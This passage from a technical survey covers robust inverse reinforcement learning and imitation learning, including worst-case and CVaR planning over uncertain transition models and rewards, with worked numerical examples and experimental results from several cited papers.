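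Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* that these penalties make the estimated reward set non-convex, so choosing a reward from it is harder. They instead relax the optimality conditions in the linear program. The resulting set is convex, so an analyst can easily search it for a reward that separates the expert from, say, a random policy.

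### Estimating the reward and the expert's beliefs together

The early joint method of Herman and colleagues (2016) uses the expert's choices to revise the transition model, which a two-stage method never does. It also accounts for demonstrations being biased towards the expert's preferred actions. On a synthetic problem and a transfer task, it needed less data and estimated both the reward and the dynamics more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

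Wei and colleagues added a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. They treat P̂ as the expert's own model of the world and choose the reward and P̂ to maximize

E_data[ log π_θ(a | s) + λ log P̂_θ(s' | s, a) ].

The policy π_θ is optimal for the estimated reward plus an entropy bonus, under the expert's estimated beliefs about the dynamics. The first term of the objective measures how well this policy explains the expert's choices, and the second measures how well the beliefs agree with the recorded transitions. This λ is the weight on the second term and is unrelated to the strength of an uncertainty penalty. A λ near zero allows the expert's beliefs to be almost anything, while a large λ assumes that the expert knew the dynamics well.

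A large λ also makes the learned policy cautious. As in Offline ML-IRL, the log-likelihood of the expert's choices is the expert's total reward, minus the value V_θ(s₀) that the learner expects from the start, plus an error term for P̂ along the expert's trajectories. With a large λ, the error term is negligible, and the method can improve the fit by lowering V_θ(s₀), for example by changing P̂. The large λ keeps P̂ close to the recorded transitions, but where data are missing, P̂ can shift towards outcomes that are bad for the learner. The learner therefore plans against adverse dynamics there, much as in robust planning, but without an explicit ambiguity set or a hand-designed penalty.

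If action 3 in the three-state example had no records, its estimated probability of reaching the good state would fall towards zero. This would make it easier to explain why the expert never took action 3, and the learner would avoid it too. However, a large λ would also make the method rely on the few lucky records in the original example and keep the estimate near 0.95, so the method is more cautious about missing data than about misleading data.

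Wei and colleagues turned this into two algorithms. BM-IRL simulates the outcomes of the expert's and the learner's actions, then adjusts the dynamics model so that the expert's actions lead to better states and the learner's to worse ones. RM-IRL assumes a large λ and only makes the learner's outcomes worse. Both algorithms also keep fitting the model to the recorded transitions. In the robot experiments, the weight on adverse outcomes was 0.01, compared with 1 for fitting the data, and much smaller weights led to severe model exploitation.

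In the 25-square grid described earlier, the expert could only move horizontally or vertically. With λ = 0.001, which Wei and colleagues consider roughly equivalent to the method of Herman and colleagues, the learned model allowed many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The method explained the expert's choices partly by attributing overly optimistic beliefs to the expert. A two-stage method also produced many diagonal moves, but in random directions. The learned model allowed far fewer diagonal moves at λ = 0.5 and λ = 10.

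In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues used the same three robots and types of transition data as Zeng and colleagues, with 10 expert trajectories and five random seeds. They took the competitors' scores from Zeng and colleagues' work. Their two algorithms, BM-IRL and RM-IRL, beat the others in 6 of the 9 settings and came very close to the best in 2 more. Offline ML-IRL clearly did best on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, perhaps because those data cover little of the expert's behaviour and the adverse dynamics became too pessimistic. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in 7 of the 9 settings, but its training was less stable and alternated between near-optimal and mediocre performance.

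These results suggest that adverse dynamics can replace an uncertainty penalty with little loss of performance. The accompanying theorem gives weaker support because it bounds the gap between the learner's and the expert's returns only if the learner never visits a state-action pair much more often than the expert does. The bound is infinite if the learner takes an action that the expert never takes, and caution matters most for such actions.

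### When the expert was wrong

The robot experts were trained by reinforcement learning in the true simulator, so they acted as if they knew the dynamics well, which people often don't. In the earlier example of a doctor who overestimates a drug's side effects, suppose the true rate is 5% and the doctor believes it is 20%. If the side effect lowers the value of the next state by 10 and γ = 0.9, this mistake lowers the drug's Q-value by 0.9 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.35. A dislike of the drug itself that lowered its reward by 1.35 would explain the same prescriptions.

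Wei and colleagues prove that such an alternative always exists. For any reward r and beliefs P, and any other beliefs P', the reward

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) − γ Σ_s' [P'(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a)] V(s')

leaves every Q-value unchanged, and so leaves the expert's policy unchanged. More demonstrations in the same environment cannot separate the two explanations.

Only the prior can distinguish between the two explanations. If the records show 100 uses of the drug and five side effects, a prior with λ = 1 favours a believed side-effect rate of 5% over one of 20% by a factor of about 12,000. With λ = 0.01, the factor is only 1.1. The demonstrations cannot determine λ either, because both explanations predict the same choices.

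A planner who knows the true rate would prescribe the drug more often than the doctor if the doctor was mistaken, but not if the doctor had a good reason to dislike the drug. A large λ makes the policy cautious about missing data, but it also favours the second explanation, so the learned policy repeats the doctor's mistake.

Demonstrations in several environments help less when the expert may be wrong about every environment, because each one adds its own unknown beliefs. Tasks with a known reward are more informative because only the expert's beliefs remain to be estimated. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased experts to future work.

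### Putting the transition model into the reward

More recent work also uses the estimated transition model inside the reward function. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a potential-based shaping term to the reward, computed by averaging a learned function of the state over the next states predicted by P̂. Some earlier methods score each recorded transition by the next state that was observed, so a lucky outcome can make a poor action look good. Averaging over P̂ removes this noise.

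If P̂ is wrong, the shaping can change the optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues bound the resulting reward error, but the bound is proportional to the number of states, so it gives no guarantee for robots with continuous states.

Their method keeps interacting with the real environment during training, so it has a chance to correct errors that a fixed dataset would leave in place. They compared it with GAIL, AIRL and DAC, three older methods that also interact with the environment, but not with Offline ML-IRL or the algorithms of Wei and colleagues. In tests with random noise and 10 expert trajectories, their method scored 2,509 on Walker2d, while GAIL, the best competitor, scored 1,263 and the expert scored 3,109. With 1,000 trajectories, DAC scored slightly higher than their method, 3,531 compared with 3,498.

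Model error remained a problem even with this extra data. On HalfCheetah without noise, the method scored 6,510, compared with 10,102 for DAC, which uses no transition model, and 13,499 for the expert. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their ensemble failed to capture the robot's complicated dynamics and that its errors built up over successive steps. Models that predict several steps at once may reduce this kind of error. *World Models* reports that one such model, the Diffusion World Model, outperformed one-step models by 44% on D4RL tasks, but those tests used offline reinforcement learning with known rewards.

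## Planning for the worst-case transition model

The methods in the previous section make a policy cautious, but they give no figure for how much error in P̂ it can withstand. Robust planning starts from such a figure. The analyst chooses an ambiguity set 𝒫 of transition models, such as all those within a confidence radius of P̂, and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P).

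If the set 𝒫 contains the true transition model, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value over 𝒫. This guarantee holds for the reward the planner uses, so it does not cover errors in the inferred reward.

### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the set is rectangular, so an adversary can choose the worst distribution over next states separately for each state and action. For a fixed policy, these choices never conflict. A worse outcome after one action lowers the value of that state, which can only lower the values of the states that lead to it. The adversary therefore does best by minimizing the expected value of the next state in every row. If the planner picks the best action against this adversary, the values satisfy

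V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s' p(s') V(s') ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the allowed distributions for that pair. The planner can start with any V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. If two guesses at V differ by at most δ in every state, their minima also differ by at most δ, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the error by a factor of 100, as in ordinary planning.

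The minimum is easy to find when 𝒫(s, a) is an L1 ball of radius ε around P̂. The adversary can then move ε/2 of the probability:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Add ε/2 to the probability of the worst next state, or less if that would take it above 1.
3. Remove the same amount from the best next state. If its probability runs out, continue with the second best, and so on.

With ε = 0.8, the adversary can move 0.4:

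| Value of the next state | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The expected value falls from 6.0 to 2.4. In the three-state example, suppose only the outcomes of the two actions available at the start are uncertain. A radius of 0.2 then lowers action 1's chance of reaching the good state from 0.7 to 0.6 and its guaranteed return from 3.32 to 2.84.

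In IRL, rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different guarantees. Under P̂, a reward of 1 in the good state is equivalent to a reward of 0.63 for taking action 1 and 0.27 for taking action 2, by the shaping formula with h = 1 in the good state and 0 elsewhere. If the planner uses the rewards on actions, the return no longer depends on where the actions lead, so the guaranteed return stays at 3.32 however large the radius is. The guarantee then leaves out the risk of errors in P̂, which the planner is supposed to guard against.

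### Why most ambiguity sets are rectangular

In a general uncertainty set, the rows of the transition matrix can depend on each other, so the adversary cannot choose each row separately. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is then NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many problems that have no known fast method.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true or false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three conditions, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". It becomes a planning problem if each variable is treated as an unknown probability that many states share. The process picks a clause at random and gives a reward only if all three of its conditions fail, which for this clause has probability (1 − x₁) x₂ (1 − x₃). The worst-case return is zero exactly when some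 assignment satisfies every clause. If the uncertainty set were rectangular, the adversary could give x₁ a different value in each state, and the problem would be trivial.

That freedom also makes rectangular sets conservative. In the three-state example, suppose the analyst knows that action 2 swaps the probabilities of action 1 and that p is between 0.4 and 0.9. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, action 1 may reach the good state only 40% of the time and action 2 only 10%, although no single p produces both results. The best guaranteed return is then 1.89, from action 1. If the adversary must choose one p for the state, the planner can pick between the actions with a fair coin, reach the good state half the time whatever p is, and guarantee 2.37.

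Grand-Clément covers both types of rectangular set and shows how to adapt the standard planning algorithms to them. A set that is rectangular only by state can require a randomized policy, as the coin toss illustrates. He points out that such policies may be hard to explain to healthcare practitioners.

Linking the actions within a state does not limit how errors combine across states. Suppose a treatment has ten stages, each with an estimated success rate of 90% and a lower confidence limit of 80%. The estimated chance of completing all ten is 35%, but it falls to 11% if every stage is at its lower limit. If the ten errors are independent, they are very unlikely to all be this bad, and there is only about a 5% chance that the true chance of completion is below 24%. One compromise, called "lightning does not strike twice", lets the transition probabilities differ from P̂ in only a limited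 number of states.

### Robust maximum causal entropy IRL

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) add an adversary to IRL itself in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. The expert acts under a transition model P_E, while the learner has a different model, P_L, and must eventually perform well under P_L. The learner sees only how often the expert visits each state, and looks for a reward function over states whose maximum causal entropy policy produces the same visit frequencies under P_L.

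Viano and colleagues leave actions out of the reward because a good action in one environment may be a bad one in another. Matching state visits also avoids the reversal described earlier for rewards that depend only on the state. If p is 0.51 but the learner believes it is 0.49, an expert who always takes action 1 still visits the good state slightly more often than the bad one, so the learner correctly infers that the good state is better.

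Their main theorem compares this learner with one whose demonstrations come from an expert acting under P_L. If d is the largest L1 distance between matching rows of P_L and P_E, the two learners' returns under P_L differ by at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof uses the fact that two policies with the same state visits earn the same return when the reward depends only on states. The learner with mismatched demonstrations therefore earns under P_L what the expert earned under P_E. The other learner earns the best possible return under P_L. The gap between them is thus the difference between the optimal returns in the two environments, which a standard inequality bounds. An analyst who imitates the expert inside an estimated simulator can use the same theorem to work out how accurate the simulator must be.

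In an example from the paper, action 1 leads to a permanent state worth 1 per step and action 2 to a permanent state worth −1. Action 1 always works for the learner, but for the expert it leads to the bad state 10% of the time. The expert always takes action 1, so a learner that matches the expert's visits has to take action 2 with probability 10%. At γ = 0.9, the learner earns 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is 18, which is the full difference between the best and worst policies. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, but in this example it is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and only the proportionality to d is exact.

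### The two-player game

To fix this, the learner trains with an opponent that accounts for the expert's bad luck. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability η and makes the worst available move. In the example, an opponent with η = 0.1 takes action 2 just often enough to match the expert's failures, so the learner can take action 1 every time. When the learner's policy runs without the opponent, it earns the full 9.

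The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute how often the mixture of the two players visits each state under P_L.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the mixture does, and lower the reward of the others.
3. Solve the game under the new reward r_w. If the learner chooses a and the opponent chooses b, the value is Q(s, a, b) = r_w(s) + γ Σ_s' [(1 − η) P_L(s' | s, a) + η P_L(s' | s, b)] V(s'), with V(s) = log Σ_a exp(min_b Q(s, a, b)). The learner takes each action in proportion to exp(min_b Q(s, a, b)), and the opponent takes the action with the lowest value.

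Once the visits match, the user keeps the learner's policy and discards the opponent. The method also recovers a reward, but fits it on the assumption that the opponent is present.

Viano and colleagues describe the game as protection against every transition model within an L1 distance of 2η, but it actually covers fewer models. In the three-state example with p = 0.7 and η = 0.1, the L1 ball includes values of p down to 0.6. The opponent can only choose between the two existing actions, so it can lower the chance of reaching the good state to just 0.66. Suppose the expert always took action 1 in an environment where p was 0.6:

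| Opponent strength η | How often the learner takes action 1 | Return under P_L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard IRL) | 75% | 2.84 |
| 0.1 (half the L1 distance) | 83% | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 3.32 |

Only an opponent with η = 0.25 can make the learner's environment as unfavourable as the expert's.

If the expert's environment is more favourable than the learner's, matching the expert may be impossible. With p = 0.9 for the expert and 0.7 for the learner, no policy reaches the good state often enough to match. Viano and colleagues give a matrix-rank condition for a matching policy to exist, but it is satisfied even in this case because it allows negative probabilities, such as a "policy" that takes action 1 with probability 1.5 and action 2 with probability −0.5. The failure to match is harmless here, since the inferred reward keeps growing until the learner takes action 1 almost every time.

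The general theory does not prove that the opponent helps. When matching is possible, the bound for the robust method is the standard bound plus 2η R_max / (1 − γ)², so it is always weaker. The case for the method therefore depends on examples and experiments.

### The grid experiments

Viano and colleagues tested the finite version on four gridworlds and on Objectworld, a grid where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. In these environments, noise sometimes sends the agent to a random square. The probability of this was between 0 and 20% for the expert and 0, 5 or 10% for the learner, and η ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the return of standard IRL fell steadily, while the return of the robust method stayed close to that of a planner that knew the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust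 method sometimes did slightly worse than standard IRL.

A further test fixed the learner's noise at 5% and varied the expert's. Returns began to fall steadily once the expert's noise exceeded 10% with η = 0.05, and 15% with η = 0.1. The protection lasted roughly until the difference in noise exceeded η. When the difference was within both values of η, the stronger opponent (η = 0.1) gave lower returns.

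These tests favour the method in two ways. The noise mixes the normal moves with random ones, much as the opponent mixes its moves with the learner's. The main comparison also reports the best η for each environment, which a user could not identify without knowing the true reward.

For continuous states, Viano and colleagues combined the opponent with relative entropy IRL, an older method that estimates visits from sampled trajectories, and trained both players by policy gradient. The agent crosses a square while avoiding a costly region in the centre. At each step it can move up to 0.05 in each direction, but with some probability it moves 0.1 towards the centre regardless of its action. The noise levels were the same as in the grids. Averaged over five random seeds, the robust version again did better than the standard one.

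### Choosing the opponent's strength

Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the expert's transition model and setting η to half the L1 distance between that model and P_L. This value is exactly right in their example, but it recovers only a third of the lost return in the three-state example. For cases where matching is impossible, they derive another formula, which gives an opponent at most half as strong.

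Setting η from a confidence radius instead has drawbacks. With 10 states, 4 actions and 100 observations of each state-action pair, the L1 radius for all pairs at once was 0.52, which suggests η = 0.26. The learner would then have only a 5% chance of acting for ten steps without interruption. With 1,000 observations of each pair, η would be 0.085 and the chance 41%. The radius also covers only sampling error, not a change of environment.

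The analyst cannot determine the right strength from state visits alone either. An expert who always takes action 1 when p = 0.6 visits each state as often as one who takes it 75% of the time when p = 0.7. If the demonstrations also record the actions, the analyst can estimate p directly, but after 60 successes in 100 attempts, p could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the matching η anywhere from 0.5 to 0.

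When no good estimate is available, the grid results favour a larger η if the expert's environment is probably the noisier one. In that setting, too strong an opponent reduced performance only slightly, while too weak an opponent reduced it more as the mismatch grew. Users who find it easier to state a required return than a radius can use the performance targets described later.

### Robust imitation without a reward

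Some methods skip the reward and make imitation itself robust. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, introduce BE-DROIL, which uses only demonstrations from one environment. It looks for the policy that solves

min_π max_{P ∈ 𝒫} E[ loss(π(· | s), π_E(· | s)) ],

where π_E is the expert's policy and the average is over the states that the expert would visit under P. The adversary moves the expert towards states where the imitation is poor, which forces the learner to improve there.

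The demonstrations do not show which states the expert would visit under another transition model, so BE-DROIL reweights the recorded transitions. The new weights must stay within a chosen distance of the original frequencies and satisfy a balance equation, which requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out of it under the expert's policy. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst weights and training the policy on the weighted demonstrations. DRBC, an earlier method by Panaganti and colleagues, has no balance equation, so its worst case can include state frequencies that no transition model could produce.

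Agrawal and colleagues tested BE-DROIL on four simulated robots with altered gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor range, averaging 100 runs for each setting. It performed better under these changes than DRBC and plain behaviour cloning on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it did best when the joints were stiffer, but lost more performance than DRBC when damping or friction increased. They attribute this to tuning, since BE-DROIL used one configuration throughout and DRBC used a separate one for each robot.

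BE-DROIL returns only a policy, and that policy is robust to fewer changes than the objective suggests. Reweighting cannot add states missing from the demonstrations, so the method does not cover changes that take the robot somewhere new. It also assumes that the expert would act the same way in the changed environment, so in the three-state example the learned policy would keep taking action 1 even if p fell to 0.2.

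Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, make robust imitation much faster by starting from a behaviour foundation model, a network that learns a family of policies from exploratory data without rewards. A short list of numbers, called the task vector, selects one policy, so the learner only has to find the vector that best fits a few demonstrations.

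Their two robust versions choose the vector with the lowest worst-case imitation loss. In RBFM-Light, the adversary takes a fixed share of weight from the best-imitated states and puts it on the worst-imitated one, just as in the L1 step above. RBFM-Heavy adds the balance equation from BE-DROIL. The times below exclude pretraining, which one model needs only once for all tasks:

| Method | Time for one task |
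|---|---|
| Foundation model without robustness | 1 minute |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |
| DRBC | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| BE-DROIL | 6 hours 10 minutes |

The experiments covered 60 combinations of task, physical change and pretraining data, with four demonstrations per task. In most of them, RBFM-Heavy did best and the non-robust version lost the most as the changes grew. On a simulated walker with added body mass, both robust versions also beat DRBC and BE-DROIL. But the advantage depended on pretraining. In a test with increased joint friction, the methods had no clear ranking after pretraining on 100,000 transitions, but a consistent one after a million. The foundation model also generated the demonstrations, so its family of policies contained the expert's. Human demonstrations might fit that family less well.

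The size of the ambiguity set again involved a trade-off. On a jumping task, small radii gave higher returns in the original environment, but returns dropped sharply when the stiffness of the ground changed. The researchers chose a radius of 0.8 based on this test and used it in all the experiments. A user with data from only one environment could not run such a test.

RBFM also returns a policy. A task vector in the pretrained model corresponds to a compressed reward, but RBFM uses that vector only to select a policy.

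### Coupled reward transfer

When the analyst knows which environment the policy will run in, a reward can help the policy adapt to it. For an expert with an entropy bonus, the reward links the Q-functions of the source environment S, where the expert acted, and the target environment T:

Q_T(s, a) = Q_S(s, a) − γ Σ_s' P_S(s' | s, a) V_S(s') + γ Σ_s' P_T(s' | s, a) V_T(s').

The first two terms on the right are the reward. The usual sequential approach estimates them first and then plans in the target environment, so an error in the source equation carries over into Q_T. Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations together and prove that this removes the first-order effect of the source error. The remaining effect typically depends on products of errors, so halving every error reduces it to about a quarter. They also bound the finite-sample error in Q_T and the loss of the resulting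 policy. Their results on a sepsis simulator were consistent with the predicted advantage over the sequential approach.

Hao and colleagues' approach, which they call minimax, estimates Q_T and a policy for one target environment, with the reward as an intermediate quantity. It is not worst-case planning, and it does not protect the policy if that environment changes later. In estimators of this kind, the maximum is usually over test functions used to detect violations of the Bellman equations, not over transition models.

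### Too pessimistic inside the set, unprotected outside it

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, call worst-case planning overly pessimistic because it assumes that the environment works against the agent. For the ten-stage treatment, the worst-case model gives an 11% chance of completion, while the best estimate is 35%. The confidence and credible sets that Petrik and Russell tested were also more conservative than necessary.

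A low prediction does no harm if the planner still chooses the right policy, but with demonstration data, pessimism often changes the choice because the expert's usual actions have far more observations than the others. Suppose each action either succeeds or fails, and an expert took one action 993 times and another 7 times. At 95% confidence, the L1 bound lowers the success rate of the common action by 4 percentage points and that of the rare one by 51. The planner therefore keeps the expert's usual action unless the rare one's estimated success rate is at least 47 points higher. This is sensible if the expert was right, but it makes it hard for the planner to improve on the expert.

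One reply is to use smaller sets, such as those that link the actions within a state. Another is to replace the minimum over the set with a quantile or an average. Nikulski and colleagues train for the average, with known features for both rewards and dynamics. On unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics in a grid, their method chose the right action 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that assumes fixed dynamics. This supports training on varied dynamics, but an average gives little protection against an unlikely model with very bad outcomes.

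The other half of the objection is that the full guarantee holds only for models in the set. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this for BE-DROIL and recommend safety audits and human oversight. A weaker guarantee holds outside the set. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true model is at L1 distance δ from the nearest model in the set, the return is at most γδ / (2(1 − γ)²) below the guaranteed value. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the return can drop by up to 4.5 out of a maximum of 10, so this weaker guarantee is often too weak to be useful. In the grids of Viano and colleagues, though, returns fell gradually once the mismatch exceeded η.

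A more serious failure occurs when the set has the wrong centre, as in the earlier example with unrecorded blood pressure. Treatment A succeeds in 90% of recorded cases but would succeed in 45% if every patient received it. The L1 distance between these two outcome distributions is 0.9, while the 95% radius after 1,000 recorded cases is about 0.09.

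## Planning for risk across posterior samples

Worst-case planning over transition models takes the reward as given, but demonstrations usually leave many rewards plausible. An analyst could plan for the posterior mean, or for the worst reward consistent with the data. Suppose a standard treatment is worth 6 under every posterior sample, while a new one is worth 10 under 95% of the samples and −30 under the rest. The new treatment has a mean of 8, so planning for the posterior mean favours it despite the 5% chance of −30. Planning for the worst reward favours the standard treatment, and would still do so if only one sample in a million were bad. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava.

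### The worst reward consistent with the data

The worst-case return often can't be used to rank policies. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the feasible reward set includes a reward of −1 everywhere. Every policy gets the lowest possible return under that reward, so all policies have the same worst case. Most methods therefore minimize regret, the expert's return minus the learner's, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward.

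Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, minimize the largest regret over both the reward and the parts of the expert's policy that the demonstrations leave open. They assume that the transition model is known and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The reward is w · φ(s, a), and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. ROIL solves

min_π max_{π_E, w} [ R_w(π_E) − R_w(π) ],

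where R_w is the return under weights w, and both π and π_E must agree with the demonstrations. Three steps turn this into a linear program:

1. Add a constraint u(s, a) = 0 to the flow constraints for every action that the expert passed over in a demonstrated state.
2. Consider only weights that put +1 or −1 on a single feature. The largest regret is a convex function of w, so its maximum lies at one of these corners. With k features, there are 2k of them.
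3. For each corner, compute the highest return that any consistent expert could earn. Then find the occupancy measure u with the smallest maximum regret over all the corners.

If the demonstrations cover every state, only one policy is consistent with them, and ROIL returns it. Methods that match the expert's visit frequencies can fail even then. For instance, if the expert demonstrates each state once, the recorded frequencies may differ greatly from those the expert's policy would produce. On a grid of 1,600 squares, one of these methods, linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), did well when the recorded states came from the expert's trajectories but poorly when they came from a random policy. ROIL did well in both cases.

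However, ROIL does not use the evidence of which states the expert visited. In the paper's example, one action leads permanently to a state with reward 1 per step and the other to a state with reward −1 per step. Even if the demonstrations cover only the good state, ROIL chooses between the two actions with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, its average return is 0, while the expert's is 9. Doko and colleagues fix this with an optional constraint that keeps the consistent policies close to the recorded visit frequencies, which is reasonable only when those frequencies reflect the expert's own behaviour.

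The same worst-case principle applies to other uses of an unknown reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the answer that minimizes the largest possible loss over the feasible reward set. They report that loss so that the user knows whether the data are sufficient. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another by finding the smallest and largest differences across the feasible rewards and returning the midpoint.

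In their small driving example, the differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which could be off by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been off by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the data did not establish which policy was better. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over the rewards. An analyst with posterior samples has one and can use it to give less weight to implausible rewards.

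### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. For a random return X and a fraction α,

CVaR_α(X) = max_σ ( σ − (1/α) E[ max(σ − X, 0) ] ).

The number σ is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which X falls short of it. Suppose a policy's returns under ten equally likely rewards are −4, 0 and eight 5s. With α = 0.2, the CVaR should be the average of the two worst returns, −2. At σ = 5, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and the formula gives 5 − 1.4/0.2 = −2. Any other σ gives −2 or less. At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and for a small enough α it is the worst return.

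The older measure, value at risk, is the cutoff between the bad cases and the rest. In this example it is 5, and it would still be 5 if the worst return were −400 instead of −4, but the CVaR would be −200. Maximizing value at risk is also NP-hard in general, whereas the CVaR formula fits into a linear program.

### The BROIL linear program

Brown and colleagues call their method BROIL. It takes N reward samples r₁, …, r_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, from MCMC or any other sampling method, and maximizes the soft-robust objective

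λ · mean return + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α of the return,

where λ is now the weight on the mean. With λ = 1, BROIL plans for the posterior mean, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction α.

Because all the samples share one transition model, a policy has a single occupancy measure u, and its return under sample i is rᵢ · u. BROIL adds a shortfall zᵢ for each sample to the usual planning program:

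maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) ( σ − (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ )
subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i, plus the flow constraints on u.

The objective gets worse as zᵢ grows, so at the optimum zᵢ equals max(σ − rᵢ · u, 0), as in the CVaR formula. The objective and constraints are linear in u, σ and z. Solving the program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states.

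The best policy may be randomized. In the earlier example, drug A is worth 1 under one of two equally plausible rewards and 0 under the other, and drug B's values are reversed. If drug C is unavailable and α = 0.5, either drug alone has a CVaR of 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin toss has a CVaR of 0.5. Over many patients, the coin toss gives an average value of about 0.5 under either reward, but about half of the patients still get the wrong drug.

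### Absolute return or regret against the expert

The program above uses the absolute return. Brown and colleagues also propose a baseline-regret version, which replaces rᵢ · u with rᵢ · (u − u_E), the learner's return minus the expert's. They estimate the expert's return from the average feature totals of the demonstrations.

The two versions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a demonstration follows a long path over white squares, and a shortcut crosses a red one. There are two equally likely reward samples, and α = 0.5, so the CVaR is the worse of the two values:

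| | White squares costly, red slightly worse | Only red squares costly | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path, absolute return | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| Shortcut, absolute return | −9 | −4 | −9 |
| Long path, relative to the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, relative to the expert | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Under the absolute version, the planner takes the shortcut, because the objective concentrates on the reward under which every path has a low return. It stays on the long path under the regret version, because only the shortcut risks doing worse than the expert. Another advantage of regret is that constants and potential-based shaping cancel under the planning model, whereas in the absolute version they can change which samples count as the worst. But regret needs a good baseline, because if the expert's feature totals come from a few lucky trajectories, the estimated regret is wrong under every sample.

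Brown and colleagues tested both versions on a grid like this one, with a single demonstration and 2,000 posterior samples, and set the CVaR to average the worst 5%. The absolute version took a shortcut through one red square, while the regret version with λ = 0 avoided red squares. BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than both maximum entropy IRL and LPAL. This comparison used the same posterior samples that BROIL optimized for, so it shows that the program works as intended, but not that the posterior is accurate.

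In a second test, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Doing nothing had a low cost on average but could be very expensive for old machines. BROIL used 2,000 rewards sampled from a prior and averaged the worst 1%. It never replaced parts with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of the four states and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR and lowered the mean only slightly. However, the worst 1% contains only 20 rewards, so another set of samples could give a noticeably different policy.

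### PG-BROIL for continuous problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known transition model. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements by training a neural network policy on trajectories from the environment. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
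2. Score every trajectory under every reward sample, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return under each sample.
3. Find the best σ in the CVaR formula by trying each of the N estimated returns.
4. Improve the policy, giving sample i a weight of pᵢλ, plus pᵢ(1 − λ)/α if the policy's return under that sample is at most σ.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each of the worst samples counts 21 times as much as an equally likely sample outside the tail. The method requires more scoring than ordinary policy gradient training, but no more trajectories per update.

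Javed and colleagues inferred the reward samples from a few human preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect trash and stay out of a grey area. In Reacher, a robot arm should touch a target while avoiding a region that the demonstrations never entered. The table shows averages per episode:

| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | Reacher: steps at the target | Reacher: steps in the unknown region |
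|---|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 102.0 | 1.7 |
| Planning for the posterior mean | 1.6 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Planning for the most likely reward | 2.6 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| RAIL, a risk-averse imitation method | 1.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

In TrashBot, the posterior mean reward for staying in the white area was about as high as the reward for collecting trash, so the robot had little reason to collect any. In many samples, the white area had a negative reward, and the robot could do well only by collecting trash. On the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five alternatives scored above 1.7.

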